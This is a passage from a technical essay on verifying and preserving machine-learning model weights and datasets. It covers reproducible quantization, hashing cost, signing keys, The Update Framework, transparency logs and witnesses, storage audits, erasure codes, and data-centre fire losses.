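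Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether anyone could do that. In August 2026 they looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 they could assess recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. All of them omitted the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, partly because GGUF has no field for it.

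The researchers tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most popular four-bit format. After the researchers supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary x86 processor. One setting specified how many bits to give each part of certain models. The other determined whether the compiler could combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This small difference in rounding can change the scale that the converter chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes.

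Fixing the compiler setting produced identical files on every platform tested and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. Without exact copies, a reader would have to tolerate small differences. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could then hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and that a carefully targeted edit could escape their statistical test. Publishing the settings seems much better than trying to judge which differences are harmless.

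### How long hashing takes

The signature takes almost no time to compute, but the program must first read and hash every byte of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, an older language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. Hashing could raise the time for each save to 60 seconds.

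For larger checkpoints the delay becomes serious. Dhekne measured verification at 307 to 312 MiB per second, or roughly 325 million bytes per second. At that rate, a checkpoint of one terabyte takes:

10¹² bytes ÷ (3.25 × 10⁸ bytes per second) ≈ 3,080 seconds, or about 51 minutes.

If a thousand graphics processors sat idle during the check, about 850 processor-hours would be wasted. Splitting the checkpoint into many files and hashing them on sixteen processor cores, each at the same rate, shortens the check to a little over three minutes, provided that the storage can deliver 5.2 gigabytes per second.

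Sentry speeds up hashing by moving it to the graphics processor, where the weights have to go anyway. SHA-256 works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, which suits a processor with thousands of small cores very badly. Gan and Ghodsi therefore use two constructions that let the cores work on different blocks at the same time. One is the Merkle tree. The other is a lattice hash, which turns each block into a long list of numbers and adds the lists together:

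L = h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(k, Mₖ), with each entry reduced modulo 2ᵈ.

Here Mᵢ is the i-th block, h is the function that hashes it, and d is the number of bits in each entry. The cores can finish in any order because the order of addition doesn't change the total. Each hash includes the block's position i because otherwise an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the total. Updating L also takes little compute. If fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) changes only block 7, the program subtracts the old h(7, M₇) from L and adds the new one.

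Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer, so an auditor can confirm which layers fine-tuning left unchanged. Gan and Ghodsi measured speed-ups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for datasets, compared with hashing on an ordinary processor. If the full 269-fold gain applied to the terabyte checkpoint, hashing would take about 11 seconds, but storage would have to supply about 87 gigabytes per second to keep up, so reading the data would probably take longer than hashing it.

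### Changes after the check

If a program hashes a model file on disk and then reopens it to load the model, an intruder can replace the file between the two reads. A 51-minute check leaves plenty of time to do this. CoSAI advises verifying a model immediately before loading it. Hashing the same bytes that are loaded into memory is safer still, and Sentry does this on the graphics processor.

Even then, the weights can change after they reach memory. Gan and Ghodsi's guarantee covers only tampering before the weights arrive on the graphics processor. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack which alters weights already in memory, on an NVIDIA A6000. It adapts Rowhammer, a known attack on ordinary memory chips. A program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory, and the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows that belong to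 someone else.

A single flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. So small a change can do this much damage because some bits in the common 16-bit number format hold the exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, which can swamp everything else the model computes.

The file on disk remains intact, so its signature still verifies. The attacker needs to run a program on the same graphics processor as the model, which is possible where customers of a cloud service share one. NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting code, a memory feature that repairs single flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed and capacity. An operator could also periodically rehash the weights in memory, but the model might give wrong answers until the next check.

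### Stolen keys and accounts

An attacker who steals a signing key can sign altered weights that pass every check. Better key protection would not have helped against the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, because the intruders altered the software while the company was building it, and the company then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI nonetheless cites the attack as an example of what leaked keys can lead to.

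When an owner discovers that someone has stolen a long-lived signing key, they revoke it by announcing that nobody should trust it any more. This also casts doubt on the owner's own signatures, even those dated before the theft, because the thief can backdate signatures. The owner usually has to sign all their models again with a new key.

Readers also have to find out about the revocation. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that on PyPI, a site that distributes software, 18.5% of the signatures from 2023 belonged to keys that their owners had since revoked. The researchers could not find the public key for another 23.4%. They tried eight public key servers, and only four responded reliably. An attacker who can block a reader's connection to such a server can hide a revocation. The reader's program then has to reject every signature until the server responds,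 or keep using a key that may be stolen.

Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave much less for a thief to steal, because nobody has to guard a signing key for years. But an attacker can target the signer's account instead. Someone who takes over an employee's Google account can request a new certificate and sign whatever they like. The signature remains valid after the certificate expires, because Sigstore is designed to let users verify a model at any later date.

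The company therefore still has to tell readers which signatures to reject. The log makes this easier, because readers can refuse anything signed between the theft and the day the company recovered the account. Signers can also watch the log for signatures they did not make. Sigstore recommends this, although its monitoring tool was still in development when version 1.1.1 came out.

### How many people sign and check

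Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Nobody seems to have published how many have an OMS signature. Older figures are for a different feature, which lets users sign each commit (a saved set of changes) to a model's repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* counted about 1,240 signed commits among 2.02 million made in 2023, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid.

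Users also could not check these signatures independently, because Hugging Face did not publish the signers' public keys and declined to give them to the researchers. Users could see the site's "verified" label but had to trust Hugging Face that it was accurate.

Some publishers now routinely sign their models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM still describes its Granite signatures as experimental. The available figures give little support for Arif and colleagues' claim that developers routinely verify model weights.

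Requiring signatures appears to increase signing more than news of attacks does. On Maven Central, the main site for Java software, signing is mandatory and 97.1% of files from 2023 had signatures. On the three sites where it was optional, including Hugging Face, the share was 1% or less. Major attacks such as SolarWinds had no clear effect on how often people signed. On the optional sites, a project that had signed once was about forty times more likely to sign a later release. The researchers suggest that setting up the first signature is a significant barrier. Another possible explanation is that security-minded developers sign everything from the start. Either way, a hub that signs during upload, as in Kaggle's prototype, removes most of the work.

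In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary joint guidance on securing AI data. They recommend using digests to check data in storage and in transit, and signing both the original data and each later revision.

CoSAI sets out three stages for adopting signing. An organisation first signs each model, then links a model's signature to those of the models it came from, and eventually adds signed statements about training and test results that software can check against a company's rules. Because suppliers will be at different stages, CoSAI says a reader's system should "gracefully degrade" when a supplier provides less evidence. As with missing signatures, this is safe only if the reader knows beforehand what each supplier normally provides.

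There are no good figures for how many people verify the models they download. The closest evidence concerns AI coding assistants that install ordinary software. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install six research programs in 1,920 trials. Some copies came with valid signatures or other evidence of origin, and some had signatures from the wrong party. The assistants opened any such evidence in only nine trials and never ran a command to verify it. Nobody had told them to check, and people who download models may behave differently. Shan concludes that the program that runs the assistant should do the verification.

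Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on that validates signed models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Operators can set up the check once instead of relying on each user to remember it. But if the system won't start without a valid signature, an intruder can stop the service by deleting the signature file, model.sig. The file is tiny compared with the weights, so operators can easily keep spare copies elsewhere.

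## Old versions and conflicting versions of a valid file

Suppose a company publishes version 6 of a model, finds that it repeats private phone numbers from its training data, and replaces it with version 7. The signature on version 6 remains valid, so if a mirror still serves that version, the file passes the checks described so far. The company could also sign two different files as version 7, and a mirror could give one to most readers and the other to a single customer.

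The Update Framework (TUF) deals mainly with old versions. Transparency logs, public lists that only ever grow, deal mainly with conflicting ones.

### Four roles and their keys

The Update Framework divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The specification doesn't depend on what the files contain, so it would work as well for a corpus or a checkpoint as for software.

- The root role signs the list of keys that readers should accept for every role. Its own keys stay offline, and the reader's program comes with a first copy of the list.
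- The targets role signs the digests and sizes of the actual files, much like the manifests in earlier sections. It can let other teams sign for some of the files.
- The snapshot role signs a list giving the current version number of every targets list.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement with the digest and version number of the latest snapshot. An automated process renews this signature often, so the key has to be on a machine that is online.

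Each of these signed lists has a version number and an expiry date. After updating the root list, the reader's program fetches the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the file, and it stops if any check fails.

Version numbers prevent rollback. The program stores the numbers it last accepted and rejects anything lower, so a mirror cannot move a reader who has accepted version 7 back to version 6. A new reader has no stored numbers and could still receive the older set until it expires.

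The snapshot prevents a mirror from combining mismatched versions of files. Suppose one team signs a training set and another signs the matching test set, and in version 5 they move 500 examples from training to test. Without the snapshot, a mirror could supply version 4 of the training set with version 5 of the test set. Both have valid signatures, but the model would train on 500 of the test examples and get a misleadingly high score. The snapshot lists version 5 for both, so the reader's program rejects the older training set.

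Freezing is harder to notice. The mirror keeps sending last week's lists, from before version 7 came out. No version number has gone down, and the program takes an unchanged number to mean nothing is new. Only the expiry date reveals the problem. If timestamps expire after three days, the reader gets an error within three days instead of being told again that everything is up to date.

Expiry turns an unnoticed freeze into a visible refusal of service, but the reader still doesn't have version 7. The specification leaves it to the application to decide how to respond to the error. Trying another mirror is often the best response, and it is safe. FINOS's *tool release metadata*, the documentation of one project that uses TUF, explains that the choice of mirror affects where the bytes come from but not what the program trusts.

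### What expiry dates and thresholds cost

Expiry dates can also cause outages. If the company's timestamp machine breaks on Friday evening and nobody repairs it by Monday night, every reader will refuse a valid checkpoint. An attacker could get the same result by keeping the machine offline. A shorter expiry period exposes a freeze sooner but leaves less time for repairs. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular renewals by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a narrow threat. They seem worthwhile for a model that gets frequent safety fixes. Someone reproducing an old experiment wants one particular version, and a digest is enough for that.

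Expiry also depends on the reader's clock. A reader whose clock is slow accepts lists that have expired, and one whose clock is fast rejects lists that are still valid. The specification notes that many users seem to have incorrect clocks and leaves the problem unsolved.

Any role can require signatures from several keys. If a role has n keys and requires t signatures, an attacker must steal t keys to forge a list, or destroy n − t + 1 to stop the role from signing. With five keys and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery harder, but losing a single key stops all signing. A new list of root keys needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones, so a reader who has been away for a year can follow the changes one at a time.

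Separating the roles also limits the damage from a stolen key. A thief who has only the timestamp key cannot add a file, because the targets role signs the digests. The thief can hide newer versions by renewing the current timestamp, but only until the snapshot expires. The thief can also set the version number so high that readers' programs, once they accept it, reject the company's genuine updates as rollbacks. The company recovers by using the root role to replace the stolen key, which makes readers' programs delete their saved version numbers.

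### Proving that a log has only grown

The keyholders can still sign two different files as version 7 and give them to different readers, and each reader's copy would pass every check. To catch this, readers need a shared record of what the company has signed.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of public logs to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a certificate authority. Someone with a false certificate can impersonate a website. Under Certificate Transparency, the system that followed, certificates go into public logs where website owners can look for ones they did not request. This makes a false certificate much harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent one from being issued. Sigstore's log, Rekor, records signatures on software and models for the same purpose.

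A log is a Merkle tree with its entries in order of arrival. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed pair is the tree head. With four entries, the tree is:

- d₁₂ = H(d₁ ‖ d₂)
- d₃₄ = H(d₃ ‖ d₄)
- R₄ = H(d₁₂ ‖ d₃₄)

New entries join at the right-hand edge, as IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes. After three more arrive, the operator computes:

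- d₅₆ = H(d₅ ‖ d₆)
- d₅₆₇ = H(d₅₆ ‖ d₇)
- R₇ = H(R₄ ‖ d₅₆₇)

The log standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021), specifies two kinds of proof. The first, an inclusion proof, shows that an entry is in the tree and works like the earlier proof that a file belongs to a checkpoint. To prove that the sixth entry is in the tree, the operator sends d₅, d₇ and R₄.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. A reader who remembers R₄ needs just one digest, d₅₆₇, and checks that H(R₄ ‖ d₅₆₇) equals R₇. If the operator had changed the second entry, the digest of the new tree's left half would no longer be R₄, and the check would pass only if the operator had found two inputs with the same digest.

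The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the old root is a node of the new tree. To show growth from six entries to seven, the operator sends R₄, d₅₆ and d₇. The reader rebuilds the old root, H(R₄ ‖ d₅₆), and the new one, H(R₄ ‖ H(d₅₆ ‖ d₇)). Both must match the signed tree heads.

### Two readers with two histories

A dishonest operator can still keep two trees that share the first four entries but differ in the fifth. The operator gives one reader tree heads and proofs from the first tree, and gives another reader tree heads and proofs from the second. All the proofs are correct, so neither reader can find anything wrong alone. They can catch the operator by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove the fraud. If the heads have different numbers of entries, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator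 can't produce.

In designing SUNDR, the file system for untrusted servers introduced earlier, Li and colleagues worked out how much readers can know without communicating with each other. They explain it with a simplified system in which the server keeps one list of every read and write. Each user signs their own operation together with the entire history before it. Before doing anything new, the user's program checks that the user's last operation is still in the list.

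Suppose Alice, a developer, and Bo, an auditor, share an evaluation record. Alice adds a failed run, and the server hides it from Bo, who then reads the record and signs a history without it. Bo's history now lacks Alice's write, and hers lacks his read. If the server ever shows Bo anything Alice signs later, his program will find that his last read is missing. To hide the failed run without being detected, the server therefore has to hide all of Alice and Bo's later operations from each other for as long as they use the system.

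The real system replaces the full history with a count of each user's operations. One set of counts can follow another only if no count has gone down. Say Alice and Bo last agreed on (A2, B1), meaning two operations by Alice and one by Bo. After her write, Alice signs (A3, B1). Bo hasn't seen that write, so he signs (A2, B2) for his own next operation. Neither set can follow the other, because Alice's count is higher in the first and Bo's is higher in the second. Anyone who sees both knows that the server has split the record.

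Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, named this guarantee fork consistency. If the server hides even one change from one user, that user and the person who made the change can never see each other's later changes without detecting the problem. Li and colleagues describe it as the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online. If Alice writes something and disconnects, and the server discards her write, Bo has no cryptographic way to tell that she wrote anything. But when Bo accepts a change from Alice, he knows they both had the same history up to that change.

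Even a little outside communication helps a lot. Alice could phone Bo and read out her latest count. Li and colleagues also suggest a trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its updates know that the server cannot have separated them for more than five seconds. If the server withholds the updates, users can see that the updates have stopped, much as an expired timestamp reveals a freeze. Users who want more protection can pause work whenever they lose contact with one another, but then any ordinary network fault also interrupts their work.

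### Witnesses

Most people who download a model will never compare tree heads with one another, so witnesses do it for them. A witness is an independent party that stores the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof before adding its signature. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard, calls such services cosigners. A witness needs little storage or computation, because it keeps only one tree head per log and checks a short proof. It doesn't check whether the log's entries are true.

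Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and readers require k witness signatures on each tree head. An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting histories, while a dishonest one may sign both. The operator can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures, but needs 2k to make both histories acceptable. The attack fails if:

2k > n + f.

With five witnesses and four required signatures, readers are protected from a split even if two witnesses are dishonest, but nobody can publish an acceptable tree head if two witnesses go offline. Requiring only three signatures keeps the log running with two witnesses missing, but a single dishonest witness is then enough for a split. Projects choosing these numbers have to decide whether a split or an outage would be worse.

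### When the log is unreachable

Signing with Sigstore requires the log to be online, but verification does not. The signer sends the log an entry and gets back an inclusion proof. Red Hat says the signature bundle saved with the model includes both the entry and the proof. A reader who already has the log's public key can therefore check the bundle without contacting the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that this check added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time, while signing added up to about a second, mostly because of the call to the log.

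A log outage delays new releases but doesn't stop readers from checking old ones. The company can wait for the log to return, but it will probably need a new signing certificate, because the certificate typically lasts only ten minutes. It can also sign with its own key without using the log, but readers who require a log entry will reject that signature.

An offline proof shows that the log's operator included an entry by a certain time, but not that the entry is still the latest. Someone who has been offline for a year can therefore detect altered weights but not outdated ones. While the log is down, publishers also can't check it for signatures they didn't make. An intruder with a stolen account could sign a malicious model and then flood the log's servers with requests to delay the account owner's discovery of the signature.

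### Sigstore's log in 2025 and 2026

Sigstore released a redesigned log, Rekor v2, on 10 October 2025, and the first version is in maintenance mode. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the new log stores its tree as tiles, which are static files that ordinary web servers can copy and serve cheaply. Sigstore starts a new log each year and archives the old one as tiles. If somebody keeps a copy, past entries can remain readable even when the server that accepts new ones has failed.

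The yearly change could itself cause some outages. Sigstore's *rekor tiles* warns that the 2025 log will shut down after a 2026 log replaces it, and strongly advises developers not to write the log's address permanently into their release programs. Programs that contain the old address will stop signing when the log shuts down, even without an attack. Each new log has a new key, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says that readers' programs receive the 2025 key through TUF. A reader without a recent TUF update may therefore be unable to check a new signature. The new log no longer timestamps its entries, so signers must get the time from a separate server, which must also be online.

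Sigstore promised built-in witnessing in *Rekor v2*, its announcement of the test version, and a release on 10 November 2025 enabled it in the log software. Witnessing protects readers only if the witnesses are independent of Sigstore and the readers' programs require the witnesses' signatures. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University also runs a monitor that checks whether the log has only been added to. But a dishonest operator could show Purdue a clean history and a reader a different one, so the monitor helps detect split views only if readers compare their tree heads with Purdue's.

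Someone also has to read the log entries, because an attacker who takes over an account can log signatures too. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the company's improvements to Sigstore's monitoring program, which can notify maintainers of new signatures for their packages.

### A log for models and their training data

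Meiklejohn and colleagues propose recording every model signature in the Rekor log, so that publishers could look for signatures they never made. They were partly responding to how easily accounts can be taken over. Researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might let an attacker upload a model in someone else's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues say model-hosting sites can handle the signing, so nobody has to build it into machine learning tools, which critics might say change too quickly for a standard method.

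They also say that readers could be sure of getting the same version as everyone else, but an inclusion proof alone doesn't establish this. A publisher could log two different files as version 7 and give each reader a valid proof for one of them. Both entries would be public, so the publisher would risk someone finding the conflict by searching for its signatures. A reader who only checks the bundle would not find it.

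The second proposal would let a trainer prove that a particular item was or was not in a training set, without revealing the other items. A photographer could ask whether a company had used a certain picture to fine-tune an image model. An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that an item is present, but it isn't designed to prove absence or to hide the rest of the set. The researchers therefore change how the trainer builds the tree:

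1. The trainer uses a secret key to compute a position in the tree for each item. For an item D, the position is a digest of H₁(D)ˢ, where s is the secret key and H₁ is a hash function that produces elements of a mathematical group.
2. At that position, the trainer stores a digest of D combined with a random number, so that nobody can identify the item by guessing it and hashing the guess.
3. The trainer publishes the root of the tree and a public key that matches s.
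4. When someone asks about an item, the trainer reveals its position, proves that the position is correct, and proves that it is occupied or empty.

Each picture must have only one position, because a trainer who could justify two could point to an empty one and deny having used the picture. The public key lets the person asking check the position without learning s. In the researchers' tests, building a tree of 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

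A proof of absence covers only the exact bytes of an item. If the trainer resized the photographer's picture before adding it, the original would have a different position in the tree, and the trainer could truthfully prove that it was absent. The proofs also don't show that the model was trained on the items in the tree. As Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, a trainer could train the model on one corpus and publish the root of another.

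## Archives on a host that may delete or withhold them

A transparency log stores a checkpoint's digest, but someone still has to store the checkpoint itself. Suppose a university lab leaves its corpus and final weights, a terabyte of data, with one outside storage company. The lab deletes its own copy to free disk space and expects to need the archive again in about three years. If the company loses part of the archive in the first month, the lab can't use its digests to detect the loss until someone downloads the files.

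Ateniese, Burns and colleagues point out in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that a host may hide an accidental loss of data to protect its reputation, or discard files that customers rarely read and sell the space again. Sengupta and Ruj (2015) give an example in *Cloud Data Auditing Using Proofs of Retrievability* of a host with 100 gigabytes of space that sells 100 gigabytes to each of two clients and stores only half of each client's data.

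### Testing whether the host still has the file

If the lab asks for a file's digest, the host can answer correctly even after deleting the file, because it can compute the digest once and keep only those 32 bytes. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) considers a better check, in which the lab hashes the file together with a secret key before uploading it and saves the result. Later the lab reveals the key and asks the host for the same value, which the host could not have computed in advance. However, each key works only once, and the host has to read the whole archive for every check. At the hashing speed Dhekne measured, this takes about 51 minutes for a terabyte.

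Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, proposed a test that reads only a small random sample:

1. The lab divides the archive into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block. It uploads the blocks and tags and keeps the key.
2. For each audit, the lab picks c blocks at random and tells the host which ones.
3. The host combines those blocks into one value and their tags into one tag, and sends back the result.
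4. The lab uses its key to check that the value and the tag match.

The third step works because anyone can combine the tags of two blocks into a valid tag for the sum of the blocks, but nobody can make a tag for a false block without the key. The host therefore doesn't have to send the blocks themselves. The challenge and the response are each slightly more than a kilobit, and the lab can repeat the test as often as it likes.

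If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, each block the lab picks has a chance of 1 − f of being intact. The lab notices the loss unless all c blocks are intact, so its chance of noticing is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᶜ.

(Picking c different blocks does very slightly better than this.) With 1% of the archive missing, the formula gives:

- 300 blocks: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%
- 460 blocks: 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 99%

The size of the archive doesn't appear in the formula. At four kilobytes each, 460 blocks come to less than two megabytes, whether the archive holds a gigabyte or a terabyte. A host that had kept only half the data would fail a test of ten blocks 999 times in 1,000.

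A project that already has a Merkle tree over its blocks can run a simpler version of this test without new cryptography. It requests 460 random blocks, each with the sibling digests that connect it to the root. For a terabyte in four-kilobyte blocks, the project would download a little over two megabytes per audit and need to keep only the root.

Neither version is good at finding small losses. If one block out of 250 million is missing, an audit of 460 blocks has about a one in 540,000 chance of finding the gap. A year of daily audits raises the chance to only about one in 1,500. Yet one missing block can make a whole file useless, for example if the file is compressed and the block held the table needed to decompress it.

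### Making small deletions harmless

An erasure code adds redundancy so that the owner can rebuild the data after losing part of it. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 5. Treat them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, work out that the line has heights 7 and 9 at positions 3 and 4, and store all four numbers. Any two of them determine the line, so the owner can lose any two and recover the rest. Reed–Solomon codes, which are widely used, do the same with more complicated curves. The data are k blocks that fix a curve, the code computes n points on it, and any k of the n points are enough to recover the curve. (Real codes use a finite number system, so the stored values don't grow.)

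Juels and Kaliski combined an error-correcting code with random audits and called the result a proof of retrievability. The lab encodes the archive before uploading it, so the host has to delete many blocks before any of the original data is lost. The code repairs small amounts of damage that an audit would probably miss, such as three random corrupted bits. It probably can't repair a file that is 20% corrupted, but each random block the lab checks then has a one in five chance of exposing the loss, and a few hundred checks make discovery almost certain.

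Encoding a terabyte as one unit would be too slow, so practical designs divide the archive into small groups of blocks and encode each group separately. If each group has 128 data blocks and 12 check blocks, the host can destroy data by deleting 13 blocks from one group, and an audit would almost never detect so few deletions. The lab therefore has to hide which blocks belong together. Juels and Kaliski do this by encrypting all the blocks and shuffling them into a secret order.

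Shuffling everything makes the archive slow to read, because disks read consecutive data more than ten times faster than scattered data. Ateniese and colleagues leave the original data in order, secretly assign its blocks to groups, and encrypt and shuffle only the check blocks. They simulated a host deleting blocks from a 140,000-block archive, encoded in groups of 140 as above, with audits of 1,137 blocks. The host's chance of destroying data without being caught stayed below one in 100,000, no matter how many blocks it deleted. The code increased storage by about 9%.

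By a rough calculation, a host that deletes 1% of the blocks at random removes an average of 1.4 from each group, far fewer than the 13 it needs. Yet the audit would miss a deletion of that size only about once in 90,000 attempts.

In Juels and Kaliski's main design, the lab also hides random check values, called sentinels, among the encrypted blocks and asks for a few of them in each audit. The host can't tell sentinels from data, so it can't delete only the data and keep the sentinels. Each sentinel works only once, because the lab reveals its position by asking for it, so the supply eventually runs out. Designs that attach an authentication code to every block avoid this limit. Juels and Kaliski estimate that encoding and sentinels make a large file about 15% bigger.

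### What passing an audit proves

A host might store an archive in any form, so saying that it still "has" the archive requires a definition. Juels and Kaliski define this with an extractor, an algorithm that rebuilds the file using only the host's answers to challenges. In this thought experiment, the host's system is frozen at the moment of an audit. The extractor sends it one challenge after another, resetting it to its frozen state each time. If the answers are enough to rebuild the file, the host had it at the time of the audit.

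The definition uses two thresholds, λ and ρ. A scheme is secure if, for every feasible strategy the host might use to set up the archive:

Pr[the host passes audits with probability at least λ, but the extractor has a non-negligible chance of failing] ≤ ρ.

A host should almost never be able to create an archive that passes audits but doesn't contain the file. *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (Shacham and Waters, 2013) gave the first schemes fully proven to meet this requirement against any such host.

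A real host, however, can remember earlier requests. Downloading a terabyte takes far more requests than auditing it, so the host can tell which is happening. It could pass every audit for three years and then refuse the download. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge this, and argue that a security definition can't rule it out unless audits look exactly like downloads. A successful audit therefore shows that the host could have returned the archive at that time, but the host might still go bankrupt the next day or demand ten times the price.

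Audits are most useful while another copy exists, because the lab can then move the archive elsewhere as soon as an audit fails. They can also be cheap. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (Anthoine, Dumas and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit of a one-terabyte file on Google's cloud that took just under five minutes and cost less than eight cents. At that price, daily audits would cost about 29 dollars a year.

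Their method needs very little extra storage but makes the host do more computation during each audit. They prove that some trade-off like this is unavoidable. If the computation per audit, t, grows more slowly than the file, then the extra storage multiplied by (t ÷ log t) must grow at least in proportion to the file's size. They say the best earlier schemes needed two to ten times the file's size in storage. That comparison seems more relevant to files that people keep editing, since Juels and Kaliski's scheme needed only about 15% extra storage for a file that never changes, such as a finished checkpoint.

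### Spreading the pieces over several hosts

The same codes can protect against losing an entire host. Suppose the lab encodes a 40-gigabyte checkpoint as ten 10-gigabyte pieces, any four of which are enough to rebuild it, and stores each piece with a different company. An archive that needs any k of its n pieces survives n − k losses, so this one survives six. The pieces take up 100 gigabytes in total. Three complete copies would take up 120 gigabytes and survive only two losses.

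Say each company has a 5% chance of losing its data during the year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces lost pieces. The lab loses three full copies only if all three companies fail:

0.05³ = 0.000125, or one chance in 8,000.

The ten-piece archive is lost if at least seven companies fail. The chances of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten failures add up to about 0.00000008, or one in 12 million.

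Suppose the lab manages all ten accounts through one administrator's login, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals or misuses it to delete everything. The chance of losing the archive rises to about 1%, roughly 120,000 times higher than before. Adding more companies wouldn't help, because the same login would control those accounts too. The lab would be only five times safer than if it kept one copy with one company.

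Giving two administrators five pieces each reduces the risk considerably. Either could delete only five pieces, leaving five, which is one more than the lab needs. If the two logins fail independently, the lab loses the checkpoint only if both are misused, or if one is misused and at least two of the remaining companies also fail. The chance of this is about one in 1,800. It can get close to one in 12 million only if no login, payment card or piece of software can remove more than one or two pieces.

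Faulty software can cause this kind of loss without any attacker. In December 2021, Kyoto University warned users in *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) that a problem with the backup program might have destroyed nearly 100 terabytes of files.

Pieces that seem separate may also be in the same place. A company that sells three copies might keep one and use it to answer audits for all three. Anthoine and colleagues describe tests for this, in which the host must store each copy in a different encoding that takes a long time to compute. A host that tries to make a missing copy on demand answers too late. These tests can show that the copies exist, but a customer who wants them in different buildings probably has to rely on a contract and an inspection.

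### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025 a battery fire broke out at a data centre in Daejeon run by South Korea's National Information Resources Service. Officials first said it had disrupted 647 government systems, but Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that they raised the number to 709 two weeks later.

The fire destroyed 96 systems. One was G-Drive, where officials had stored their working documents since 2018 instead of on their own computers. GovTech's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* puts the loss at 858 terabytes. Jeong (2025), in *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available*, reports that G-Drive had no external backup because of its large-capacity, low-performance design. GovTech reports 125,000 users and Jeong 750,000, but the higher figure seems to be the total number of public officials.

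G-Drive could have passed a possession audit on 25 September, because all of its files were there. The audit would not have shown that they were all in one building.

At the time, the Interior Ministry said that most other systems at the centre were backed up daily, both on separate equipment there and at a remote site. State auditors reported a year later that many of the backups were badly placed. According to Kim, in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, 237 of 690 backup installations were in the same server room as the originals, and in some cases both burned. Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and just seven of those helped in the recovery. At least 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took three weeks or more to restore.

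Full recovery from the data centre fire took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The newspaper puts the actual damage at 351.1 billion won, compared with the data centre's estimate of 59.7 billion. According to Segye Ilbo's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*, the smaller figure covers only direct damage and the larger one includes costs to society, so the two aren't really comparable.

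The Ministry of Personnel Management, which had required staff to keep all documents on G-Drive, suffered most. Government offices that had used G-Drive less strictly lost less. The ministry's staff tried to reconstruct their work from emails, printed records and files saved on their own computers in the previous month. Documents that had gone through formal approval were also stored in another government system.

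In October 2026 the government announced that another centre would copy 121 of the Daejeon systems in real time by the middle of 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. This protects against a fire, but unless the second centre keeps earlier versions, erasing a file in Daejeon will also erase the copy almost at once.

Customers of a commercial host may not know whether the host has a backup of their data. After a fire at a Delhi data centre in June 2026, the phone card company Matrix Cellular feared it had lost more than 20 years of data. Its chief executive said in Business Standard's *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted* that the host had not restored a backup after 20 days, and should have done so by then if one existed.

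### Hosts that return false pieces

A dishonest host can return a false piece of the archive, whereas a destroyed disk returns nothing. How much harm a false piece does depends on whether the reader can recognise it as false.

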